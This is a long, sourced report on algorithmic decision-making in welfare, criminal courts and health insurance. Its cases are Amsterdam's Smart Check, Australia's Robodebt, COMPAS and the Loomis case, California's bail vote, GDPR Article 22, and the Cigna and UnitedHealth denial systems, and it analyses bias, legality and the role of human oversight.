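The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had decided which of those cases deserved investigation, and the city admitted that their labels were partly subjective. More than half of the cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data is likely to overestimate how many ordinary applicants deserve investigation.

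### Removing one bias

Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, even though nationality was not an input.

Whether a model is biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports obtained figures for the original version of Smart Check that show how much:

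| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse than Dutch ones on the first three measures but better on the last, since flags against them were less likely to be mistakes. The figures imply that the staff who labeled the applications thought about 47% of the Dutch ones and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation. When two groups differ in this way, making a model fairer by one measure makes it less fair by another, so no adjustment could have removed all four gaps.

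Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had deserved investigation counted for more if the person had a Western nationality and for less if not. The city weighted cases that had not deserved investigation the opposite way. This weakened the statistical link between a migration background and suspicion. In the next test, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate.

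Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be flagged by mistake, and the new weights widened that gap. Amsterdam had not tested for parenthood and did not notice. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a similar problem, in which a model could be fair to migrants overall but unfair to migrant women.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organizations do before automating. They were biased too, but in a different way, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The best argument for systems like Smart Check is that an agency can measure a model's bias before using it and then try to correct it, while individual caseworkers' prejudices may go unrecorded for decades.

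Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, got the city to drop age and several other inputs from the model, but in March 2022 it still called for an end to the project. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was "disproportionate". The claimants in the SyRI case had made much the same argument about balance, and reducing the model's bias would not have addressed it. The city continued, with approval from its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, among others.

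### What the pilot found

In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. The city wanted to know whether Smart Check was free of bias and better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

Smart Check was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and the share that proved justified barely changed. Its bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

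The excess of investigations was probably easy to fix. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the city had set the cut-off score too low, an expected result of training on so many suspicious cases. The reversed bias was harder to explain. Chance may account for some of it, since 1,600 applications produce fairly few mistakes in each group. People who applied in 2023 may also have differed from those in the earlier data. Because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

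Members of the project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, though the city could only estimate the total.

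Amsterdam stopped before the system had affected many people, and a test result gave officials a reason to stop. Stopping was also easy because the city could return to its old process. But in that process, caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. For this reason, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said her group had always said so. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

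Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. He also said that it was perhaps "not yet" the time to do so, which suggests a pause more than a permanent refusal.

### How Robodebt created debts

Software in the Dutch systems chose people for staff to investigate. Robodebt went much further by calculating debts and demanding payment. Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had long compared its records with the tax office's. Its staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, contacting recipients and, if necessary, their employers. Robodebt was meant to examine some 867,000 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over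 five years.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, investigated Robodebt in 2022 and 2023. Its account of how the scheme worked appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The system compared an employer's figure for a person's earnings with what the person had told the department. If the figures differed, the person received a letter with instructions to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread the total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year.

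Suppose that a person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefits with no income. The person reports all this correctly. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the system divides by 26:

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income assumed by the system | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

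The yearly total is right, but the system now treats the person as having hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. The size of the false debt depends on the benefit's rules. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in all, even though the person owes nothing. The department could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to A$6,077.50.

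Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked in this example if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, because the system would then have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights worked. But employers only had to report the financial year, and many people on benefits have irregular work. Australian law based benefits on actual fortnightly income so that these people would get help when they earned little.

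The scheme also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Staff had previously needed evidence that a debt existed, but recipients now had to show that it did not, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people toward the website.

In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could expect most people not to reply, and a failure to reply led to averaging. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who went through the online system. According to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023), the commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in how this online phase calculated debts and notified people of them.

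### Why it continued despite legal doubts

Lawyers raised the central problem before the scheme began. In November 2014 they advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison, who later became prime minister, agreed that they should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes.

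Within two weeks the warning had disappeared. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging and said no legislation was required. The royal commission thought parliament and the public would certainly have resisted a new law, which would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

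The online system began sending about 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. By December, newspapers were carrying many reports of people with plainly wrong debts, including some who had first learned of the debts from debt collectors. The press also reported a young man's suicide. The department paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry.

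The Ombudsman's inquiry ended up protecting the scheme. Social Services obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or court ruling. When the Ombudsman pressed for the 2014 advice, officials falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system's rules matched the law. The online system resumed, and for the next two years ministers answered critics by citing his report.

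People could also challenge their debts at a tribunal, and some won because averaging did not prove what they had earned, but each win helped only the person who had brought the challenge. Human Services recalculated that person's debt and otherwise ignored the ruling. Its own procedures required it to refer such rulings to Social Services for a possible appeal, but it did not. The tribunal also did not publish decisions at that level.

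In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services, in a draft, that the law did not permit averaging. The department neither asked the firm to finish the advice nor acted on it. The government had put Robodebt's savings into its budget, so an official who took the legal warnings seriously would have had to tell ministers that they could not count on those savings.

### The Amato case and the cost

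Two recipients succeeded where the tribunal cases had not, by asking the Federal Court to rule on the averaging method. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging had no legal basis. Human Services recalculated the applicant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court ruled. But it also followed the lawyers' suggestion to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers.

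The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the same period. On 19 November, shortly before formally settling the second case, *Amato*, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based only on such data. As part of the settlement, the court declared that month that averaged income information was not enough to show that a debt existed.

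Robodebt produced about 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, was an early critic of the scheme. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to some 381,000 people and to cancel the debts that others had not yet paid. Carney puts the total repaid or written off at A$1.751 billion.

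Recipients had also brought a class action, which the government settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. They received about A$112 million in 2022. Their lawyers appealed against the settlement in 2024, after the royal commission published its findings. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The new settlement could cost A$548.5 million including administration and legal costs (SBS, *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*). The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*).

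These sums bring the total to about A$2.4 billion, more than the A$1.7 billion the government had hoped to save. Much of that total is money the government had no right to collect, so not all of it is a loss of public money. But the total excludes the cost of the staff the department had to hire when the online system failed, and the harm to people who spent years believing they were in debt.

### What the royal commission found

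The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found dishonesty and collusion to hide Robodebt's lack of a legal basis. She also found that the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner and the office that coordinates government legal work had not hindered the scheme.

Holmes did not accept that widespread cheating had justified the scheme. The evidence before her was that welfare fraud in Australia was minuscule, though ministers had spoken for years as if it were common. The Dutch judges took a different view of fraud in the Netherlands, but they relied on figures that nobody in the case had disputed.

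CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports that the commission identified automation as "a key factor in the harm" because it had removed people from the process. The commission also accepted that automation, done well, could make government services faster and cheaper. Averaging would have been unlawful even by hand, and staff had occasionally used it before 2015, often with the recipient's agreement. The software allowed the department to apply it to hundreds of thousands of people before anyone had looked at their cases.

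Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026, the commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because key admissions from its investigation could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

### Automation after the abandoned systems

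Neither country has stopped automating its welfare system. In October 2023, a month before Smart Check ended, Amsterdam's city government wrote that giving up algorithms entirely was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). It gave the example of cars that scan number plates to check whether drivers have paid for parking.

Amsterdam has since changed what it uses algorithms for in welfare. A tool introduced in July 2025 identifies requests for local tax relief that qualify, and an employee makes the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. Another tool fetches welfare recipients' income data so they no longer have to fill in a paper declaration, the Algorithm Register shows. Both tools can make mistakes, but an employee can still consider an application that the tax tool overlooks. De Zwart had suggested going further, with an algorithm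 to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied.

Global Voices reported that other Dutch municipalities were still using algorithms to look for welfare fraud in 2023, and that most did not let journalists or researchers examine them. The Dutch act implementing European data protection rules lets public bodies fully automate some individual decisions that their legal duties require, but not decisions based on profiling. A system that scores people and leaves the decision to an employee can therefore be lawful, if it meets the standard that SyRI failed. Systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reclaim those benefits, are high-risk under the European Union's AI Act but not forbidden.

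Australia gave up one method of calculating debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, but did not recommend banning them. Under the framework, agencies would tell people when they used automation, publish the rules and algorithms, and offer a clear way to seek review. The commission also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems. From 10 December 2026, changes to the Privacy Act will require federal agencies and many companies to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or help to make.

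Carney asked how the Australian reforms would handle another flawed system. He concluded that individuals now have adequate ways to correct decisions about themselves, but that the reforms neglect harm to large groups and do little about the political and financial pressures that produce such schemes. Under Robodebt, people could already win their own cases at the tribunal, but the department kept sending letters to everyone else.

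## Risk scores and automated judgments in criminal courts

Robodebt's software calculated what a person owed, and the debt stood unless that person disproved it. Criminal courts have given software less control over the outcome. They have mostly accepted risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. A judge may read the score and decide how much weight to give it. Courts have mostly refused fixed rules that would jail everyone above a certain score and leave the judge nothing to decide.

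Judges also apply fixed rules such as minimum sentences, which many legislatures require them to impose even when they think the sentence unjust. Unlike a risk score, which is based on what other people with similar records went on to do, a minimum sentence depends on what the defendant did, and the prosecution has to prove it.

### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with an assessment from COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe had designed for prison and probation staff. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, any new crime, and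 a new violent crime. Loomis scored high on all three.

The background report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone went to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited the scores as a factor in the sentence anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

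Loomis appealed on three grounds: he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, the score described a group rather than him, and it took his gender into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 answers about his criminal history printed in the report, such as his 12 previous arrests. They accepted the use of gender because men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored it would misjudge both. On group data, they conceded that a sentence determined by the score would raise a constitutional problem, but they found the score useful to the judge as one factor among several.

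The answer on secrecy is the weakest of the three. A defendant who confirms that he has 12 arrests still cannot tell whether the formula weights them sensibly. A defense expert testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Four years later, a Dutch court struck down the SyRI risk model largely because the government would not disclose how it worked.

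The Wisconsin court limited what judges may do with COMPAS. They may use it to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the terms of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate in practice, since a judge who finds that an offender cannot live safely in the community has largely decided on prison.

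In Wisconsin, every background report with a COMPAS score must now carry five warnings. First, the formula is secret. Second, the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. Third, some studies suggest that the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. Fourth, it compares defendants with a national sample, and at the time nobody had validated it for Wisconsin. Fifth, Northpointe, the company that made it, did not develop it for sentencing.

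The warning about minorities came partly from an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, by the news organization ProPublica. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both claims can be true when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, for the same reason that Amsterdam could not remove every gap from Smart Check.

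The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge said it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the justices agreed that he had given the score little or no weight. Nobody can test such a statement, and a judge who relied heavily on a score could satisfy the court by listing other reasons too. Wisconsin's corrections department had a standard that an outsider could check, because it expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal.

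### California's vote on cash bail

Judges also use risk scores to decide who waits for trial in jail. In California, as in most states, many defendants can go free by paying bail, and those who cannot pay often stay in jail. Senate Bill 10, which the governor signed in 2018, would have abolished cash bail. Under the replacement described in KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California*, most people arrested for misdemeanors would go free automatically, people accused of violent crimes would stay in jail, and people arrested for less serious felonies could ask a judge for release, with a risk score to advise the judge.

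Human Rights Watch (2018) pointed out that, under the bill as it stood that August, nobody whose score earned a "high risk" label could leave jail before a first court appearance, and the law would then presume that the person should stay there. Officials would set the cutoff score for that label, so they could jail more or fewer people without any change in the defendants.

The bail industry collected enough signatures to suspend the law and put it to voters in November 2020 as Proposition 25. The law's opponents had very different aims. Bail companies were defending a business worth about $2 billion. In the ballot arguments in the California Secretary of State's *Prop 25*, a county sheriff and a victims' group warned that the law would endanger the public and let defendants skip court, while the state president of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, warned that computer models would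 discriminate against minorities. Human Rights Watch, which also opposed the bail industry, argued in *Californians Should Reject Proposition 25* (2020) that the law would probably put more people in jail. Defense lawyers had fought the bill from the start. Eric Schweitzer, president of their association, said that a client whom an untrustworthy algorithm presumed unsafe "can't get out", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system* (2020).

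Supporters answered that judges, not algorithms, would make the decisions. They also had a strong argument against the existing system. Kenneth Humphrey, an elderly man accused of stealing $5 and a bottle of cologne, had spent almost a year in jail because he could not pay bail.

EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) reported that 56% of voters rejected the law. Voters who liked cash bail and those who wanted far fewer people in jail both had reason to vote no, so the result does not show what voters thought of algorithms.

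The Pretrial Justice Institute's change of mind is clearer evidence of a moral objection. The non-profit had spent years urging courts to replace cash bail with risk tools. In its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (February 2020), it wrote, "We made a mistake." It had never supported using the tools to decide who stayed in jail, and it now also opposed using them to set conditions such as curfews and electronic tags, because the tools are based on arrest and court records, which reflect unequal policing. It added that some places with risk tools had released many more people and many had not, but that racial disparities had persisted in both.

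However, judges without a risk tool read the same arrest records. Research cited in the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026) suggests that validated tools can predict better than unaided judges. The institute's position is strongest if courts can release people without predicting anything, for example by limiting detention to a few serious charges.

California courts kept using risk tools after the vote and the institute's reversal. Many counties already had them in place, and the state continued to pay for them. The Judicial Council reports that all 58 of the state's trial courts now use them to inform judges, who received 191,381 risk reports in the year to June 2025. State law requires counties to validate their tools and disclose how they work. In 19 counties, software sends each report to the court as soon as it is complete, so a judge can order a release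 at night or from home.

Voters also kept cash bail. Outside Los Angeles, which did not supply data, about 82,000 people got out by posting bail that year, compared with about 67,000 released by judges who had reviewed a risk report.

### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

The European Union's general rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. An organization relying on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

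Police and criminal courts fall under a separate directive from 2016. Its Article 11 likewise prohibits solely automated decisions that harm a person's legal position or significantly affect them, unless a national law authorizes the decision and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. It has no exception for contracts or consent.

French law goes further and has, since 1978, barred courts from basing any decision that involves assessing someone's behavior on automated processing that evaluates their personality. The ban is not limited to decisions based solely on such processing, so a French judge could not comply by listing other reasons, as the judge in Loomis did. The EU's AI Act falls between the two. It bans software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality traits, and it classifies AI that helps judges research and apply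 the law as high-risk. Its preamble adds that a human must make the final decision.

The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves an obvious way around it, which is to have a person sign whatever the machine recommends. The Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, dealt with a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA gave only a rough outline, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

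The Court of Justice rejected the argument that only the bank had made a decision. The German court had found that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such a "determining role". Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision and the bank did not know how the score worked. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

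American and European judges apply a similar test, whether the score determines the outcome, but they use different evidence. The Wisconsin justices relied on one judge's account of his own reasons, while the European judges relied on what banks did across many applications, which is harder to disguise. If a court read the 2016 directive the same way, a risk score that judges almost always followed could count as a prohibited decision, even if a judge signed the ruling.

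Governments have since moved to loosen these rules. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. Organizations there may now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, if they tell the person affected and let them contest the result and have a human review it. The old restriction still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

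In the EU, the European Commission proposed a change to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states also had reservations, and a draft of their first compromise text left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed on a common position on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. Negotiations on the final law will follow.

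### What judges do with the scores

All of these rules rely on judges to decide well when to depart from a score. The best evidence on whether they do comes from two states that introduced scores and left judges free to ignore them.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. It also made release without cash bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could override this if they gave a reason. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, examined more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the effect faded over the following years as judges returned to old habits. Missed hearings and crimes by people awaiting trial also rose. Because the law took effect statewide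 at once, the study gives good evidence of the law's immediate effects but weaker evidence of why the effect on releases faded.

Overrides also varied by defendants' race. Alex Albright, in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that Kentucky judges released white and Black defendants without cash bail at similar rates before the law. After it passed, the rate rose to more than 35% for white defendants but only a little over 25% for Black defendants. Part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the new default more readily. But judges also overrode it more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

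Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing nonviolent felons statewide in 2002, hoping to divert the lowest-risk 25% of those bound for prison or jail. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after the change in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). Defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones, so judges were using the scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges again seemed to use the scores less over time.

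Virginia judges departed from the risk scores mainly because of how they viewed young defendants. Youth raises a risk score because young offenders are more likely to commit another crime. Judges tend to treat it as a reason for mercy because they consider the young less to blame, and they often gave young defendants lighter sentences than the scores suggested. Following the scores strictly would have sent more young people to prison. Whether the judges were making a mistake depends on how much a sentence should reflect blame as opposed to the risk of another crime.

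John Raphling, a Human Rights Watch researcher who campaigned against Proposition 25, described a different pattern in Vice's *California Bill Would Mandate Crime Prediction Algorithms Instead of Cash Bail*. He said judges often override advice to release someone but rarely override advice to detain. That would make sense for a judge worried about blame, since a murder by a released defendant makes the news but the jailing of a harmless one does not. The Kentucky results fit his claim about release advice, but judges in Virginia were willing to be lenient to young people with high scores.

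California's courts report better results. According to the California Courts Newsroom's *Pretrial Programs Released More Defendants Before Trial, Decreased Rearrest Rates*, their pilot programs increased releases, with the largest increase for Black defendants. But the courts were evaluating their own programs, which also paid for services such as supervision, so the results can't be attributed to the scores alone.

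### The case for letting an algorithm decide

Weak results from advisory scores are also an argument for automation, since the judges may be the cause. The best support for this view is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jure Leskovec, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan. They trained an algorithm on bail decisions in New York City from 2008 to 2013 to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law allowed judges to consider.

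The judges made large mistakes. They released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed a hearing. In a simulation, the algorithm could cut missed hearings by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed hearings. It could also reduce the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail while achieving these gains, and crimes by released defendants fell too.

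Any such estimate is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge may have seen something worrying that the data do not record, such as a threat shouted in the courtroom. To get around this, the team used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, though they receive similar cases. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The algorithm picks the ten it rates riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and counts them as jailed. The remaining 80 all went free, so the team could compare their recorded behavior with that of the strict judge's 80, and it found that the algorithm's group missed fewer hearings.

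This comparison can only test the effect of jailing more people than the lenient judges did. To make the larger claim that a court could jail 41.9% fewer people, the team had to assume that jailed defendants, if released, would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. They varied this assumption and still found gains, but the exact figure depends on it.

A more basic objection is that judges may not have been trying to do what the algorithm does. Stevenson and Doleac argue that studies of this kind can count deliberate leniency, such as mercy for the young, as a prediction error. This objection is weaker for bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, than for sentencing, where judges must also weigh blame and deterrence.

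A missed hearing is also a poor measure of danger. People miss court because they forget the date, cannot get time off work or have no transport, and courts can address these problems without jailing anyone. In California, 53 of the 58 counties now send reminders. An algorithm trained on past cases attributes the risk of a missed hearing to the defendant, even though part of it depends on how the court operates.

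Finally, the simulation assumes that courts would follow the algorithm every time, which is the fixed rule they have refused to adopt. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of judges in a large American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. A court that banned overrides would therefore gain accuracy on average but lose its best judges' corrections. It would also jail legally innocent people without anyone having decided that each of them should be jailed, and no gain in accuracy would remove that objection.

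### AI judges and arbitrators

Newer AI can read evidence and draft a reasoned judgment, as well as produce a score. China has done more than most countries to put such software into its courts, but it has also set one of the clearest limits on its use. In December 2022 its Supreme People's Court instructed lower courts that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. Judges may use its output only as a reference, and they remain responsible for the judgment. As in Wisconsin, the rule restricts the software's role on paper but barely addresses how often a busy judge must disagree with it.

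In 2019 Wired reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for contract disputes worth less than €7,000. Other outlets repeated the story for years, but in 2022 the Estonian justice ministry said it had no such project.

Private arbitration has gone further. Companies often agree to take disputes to an arbitrator instead of a court, and they can choose almost anyone. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began to offer an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing, without witnesses. It developed the system using more than 1,500 of its past construction awards. The AI summarizes each side's claims, has each side check its summary, and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. Both companies have to agree to use the system, or the dispute goes to an ordinary arbitrator.

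## Health insurers and the rule that a clinician must deny care

Unlike companies that opt for an AI arbitrator, patients have no choice about the software their health insurer uses to decide whether to pay for treatment. Several American states have responded by requiring that a doctor or another qualified clinician make any decision to deny care, while still allowing software to help approve it.

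### Why cheap denials pay

Insurers can refuse to pay for treatment that they do not consider "medically necessary" for the patient's condition. In prior authorization, a doctor asks the insurer for approval before treating the patient, so a refusal can stop the care. In claim review, the insurer examines the bill after treatment, and a refusal leaves someone else to pay it.

Insurers can use software in either process to compare the codes for a diagnosis and a treatment with a list of accepted pairs, predict how long a patient will need care, or read the medical records and recommend a decision.

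Without automation, a nurse usually screens a doubtful claim and a doctor employed by the insurer reviews it. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so insurers often found it cheaper to pay a small bill than to question it.

Suppose a bill is for $350 and refusing it takes $300 of staff time. If 5% of patients appeal and all of them win, the insurer avoids paying an average of $332.50 per refused bill, but gains only $32.50 after paying its staff. If software cuts the cost of refusing to almost nothing, the insurer keeps nearly all of the $332.50, less what it spends on appeals.

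The 5% is the insurer Cigna's own estimate for one of its systems. PBS News Hour reported that customers appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in federal data for 2021. Patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's traditional insurance for older and disabled people, appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization. About 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned, according to figures that a congressional committee cited in 2023 and ProPublica reported. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 80% can't be applied to all refusals, but some of the patients who didn't appeal would probably have won.

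Refusing to pay for useless treatment also holds down premiums and can spare patients from harm. These benefits depend on the insurer refusing the right bills, but an insurer that hears from few of the people it refuses has little reason to check whether it did.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It was more than a decade old and much simpler than modern AI. The system checked claims against a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. It marked claims that didn't match for denial, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

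According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

A 2014 Cigna presentation shows how the system made small claims worth denying. Cigna was then paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system. Officials estimated that adding the test to the list would let the company deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If each denial had cost a few hundred dollars to process, Cigna would have lost money. Cigna made the change even though the presentation acknowledged that it would "create a negative customer experience".

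Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through his employer, received a PXDX denial for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed his records and upheld the denial because they did not show an earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care, because patients had already received the tests. It also rejected the claim that its doctors denied bills without examining them, but would not explain further.

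Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, alleging that it had broken a California requirement to examine claims individually. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX was an "algorithm" and noted that the court had dismissed several of the patients' legal claims. Six plaintiffs signed the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), but only two remained in the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 24 August, in which both sides asked for more time to gather evidence. The court had not yet decided whether the two could represent other patients or whether PXDX was lawful.

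### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a rehabilitation centre. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed the tool. The families allege that UnitedHealth used it to override doctors and cut off care that its Medicare Advantage plans had promised to cover.

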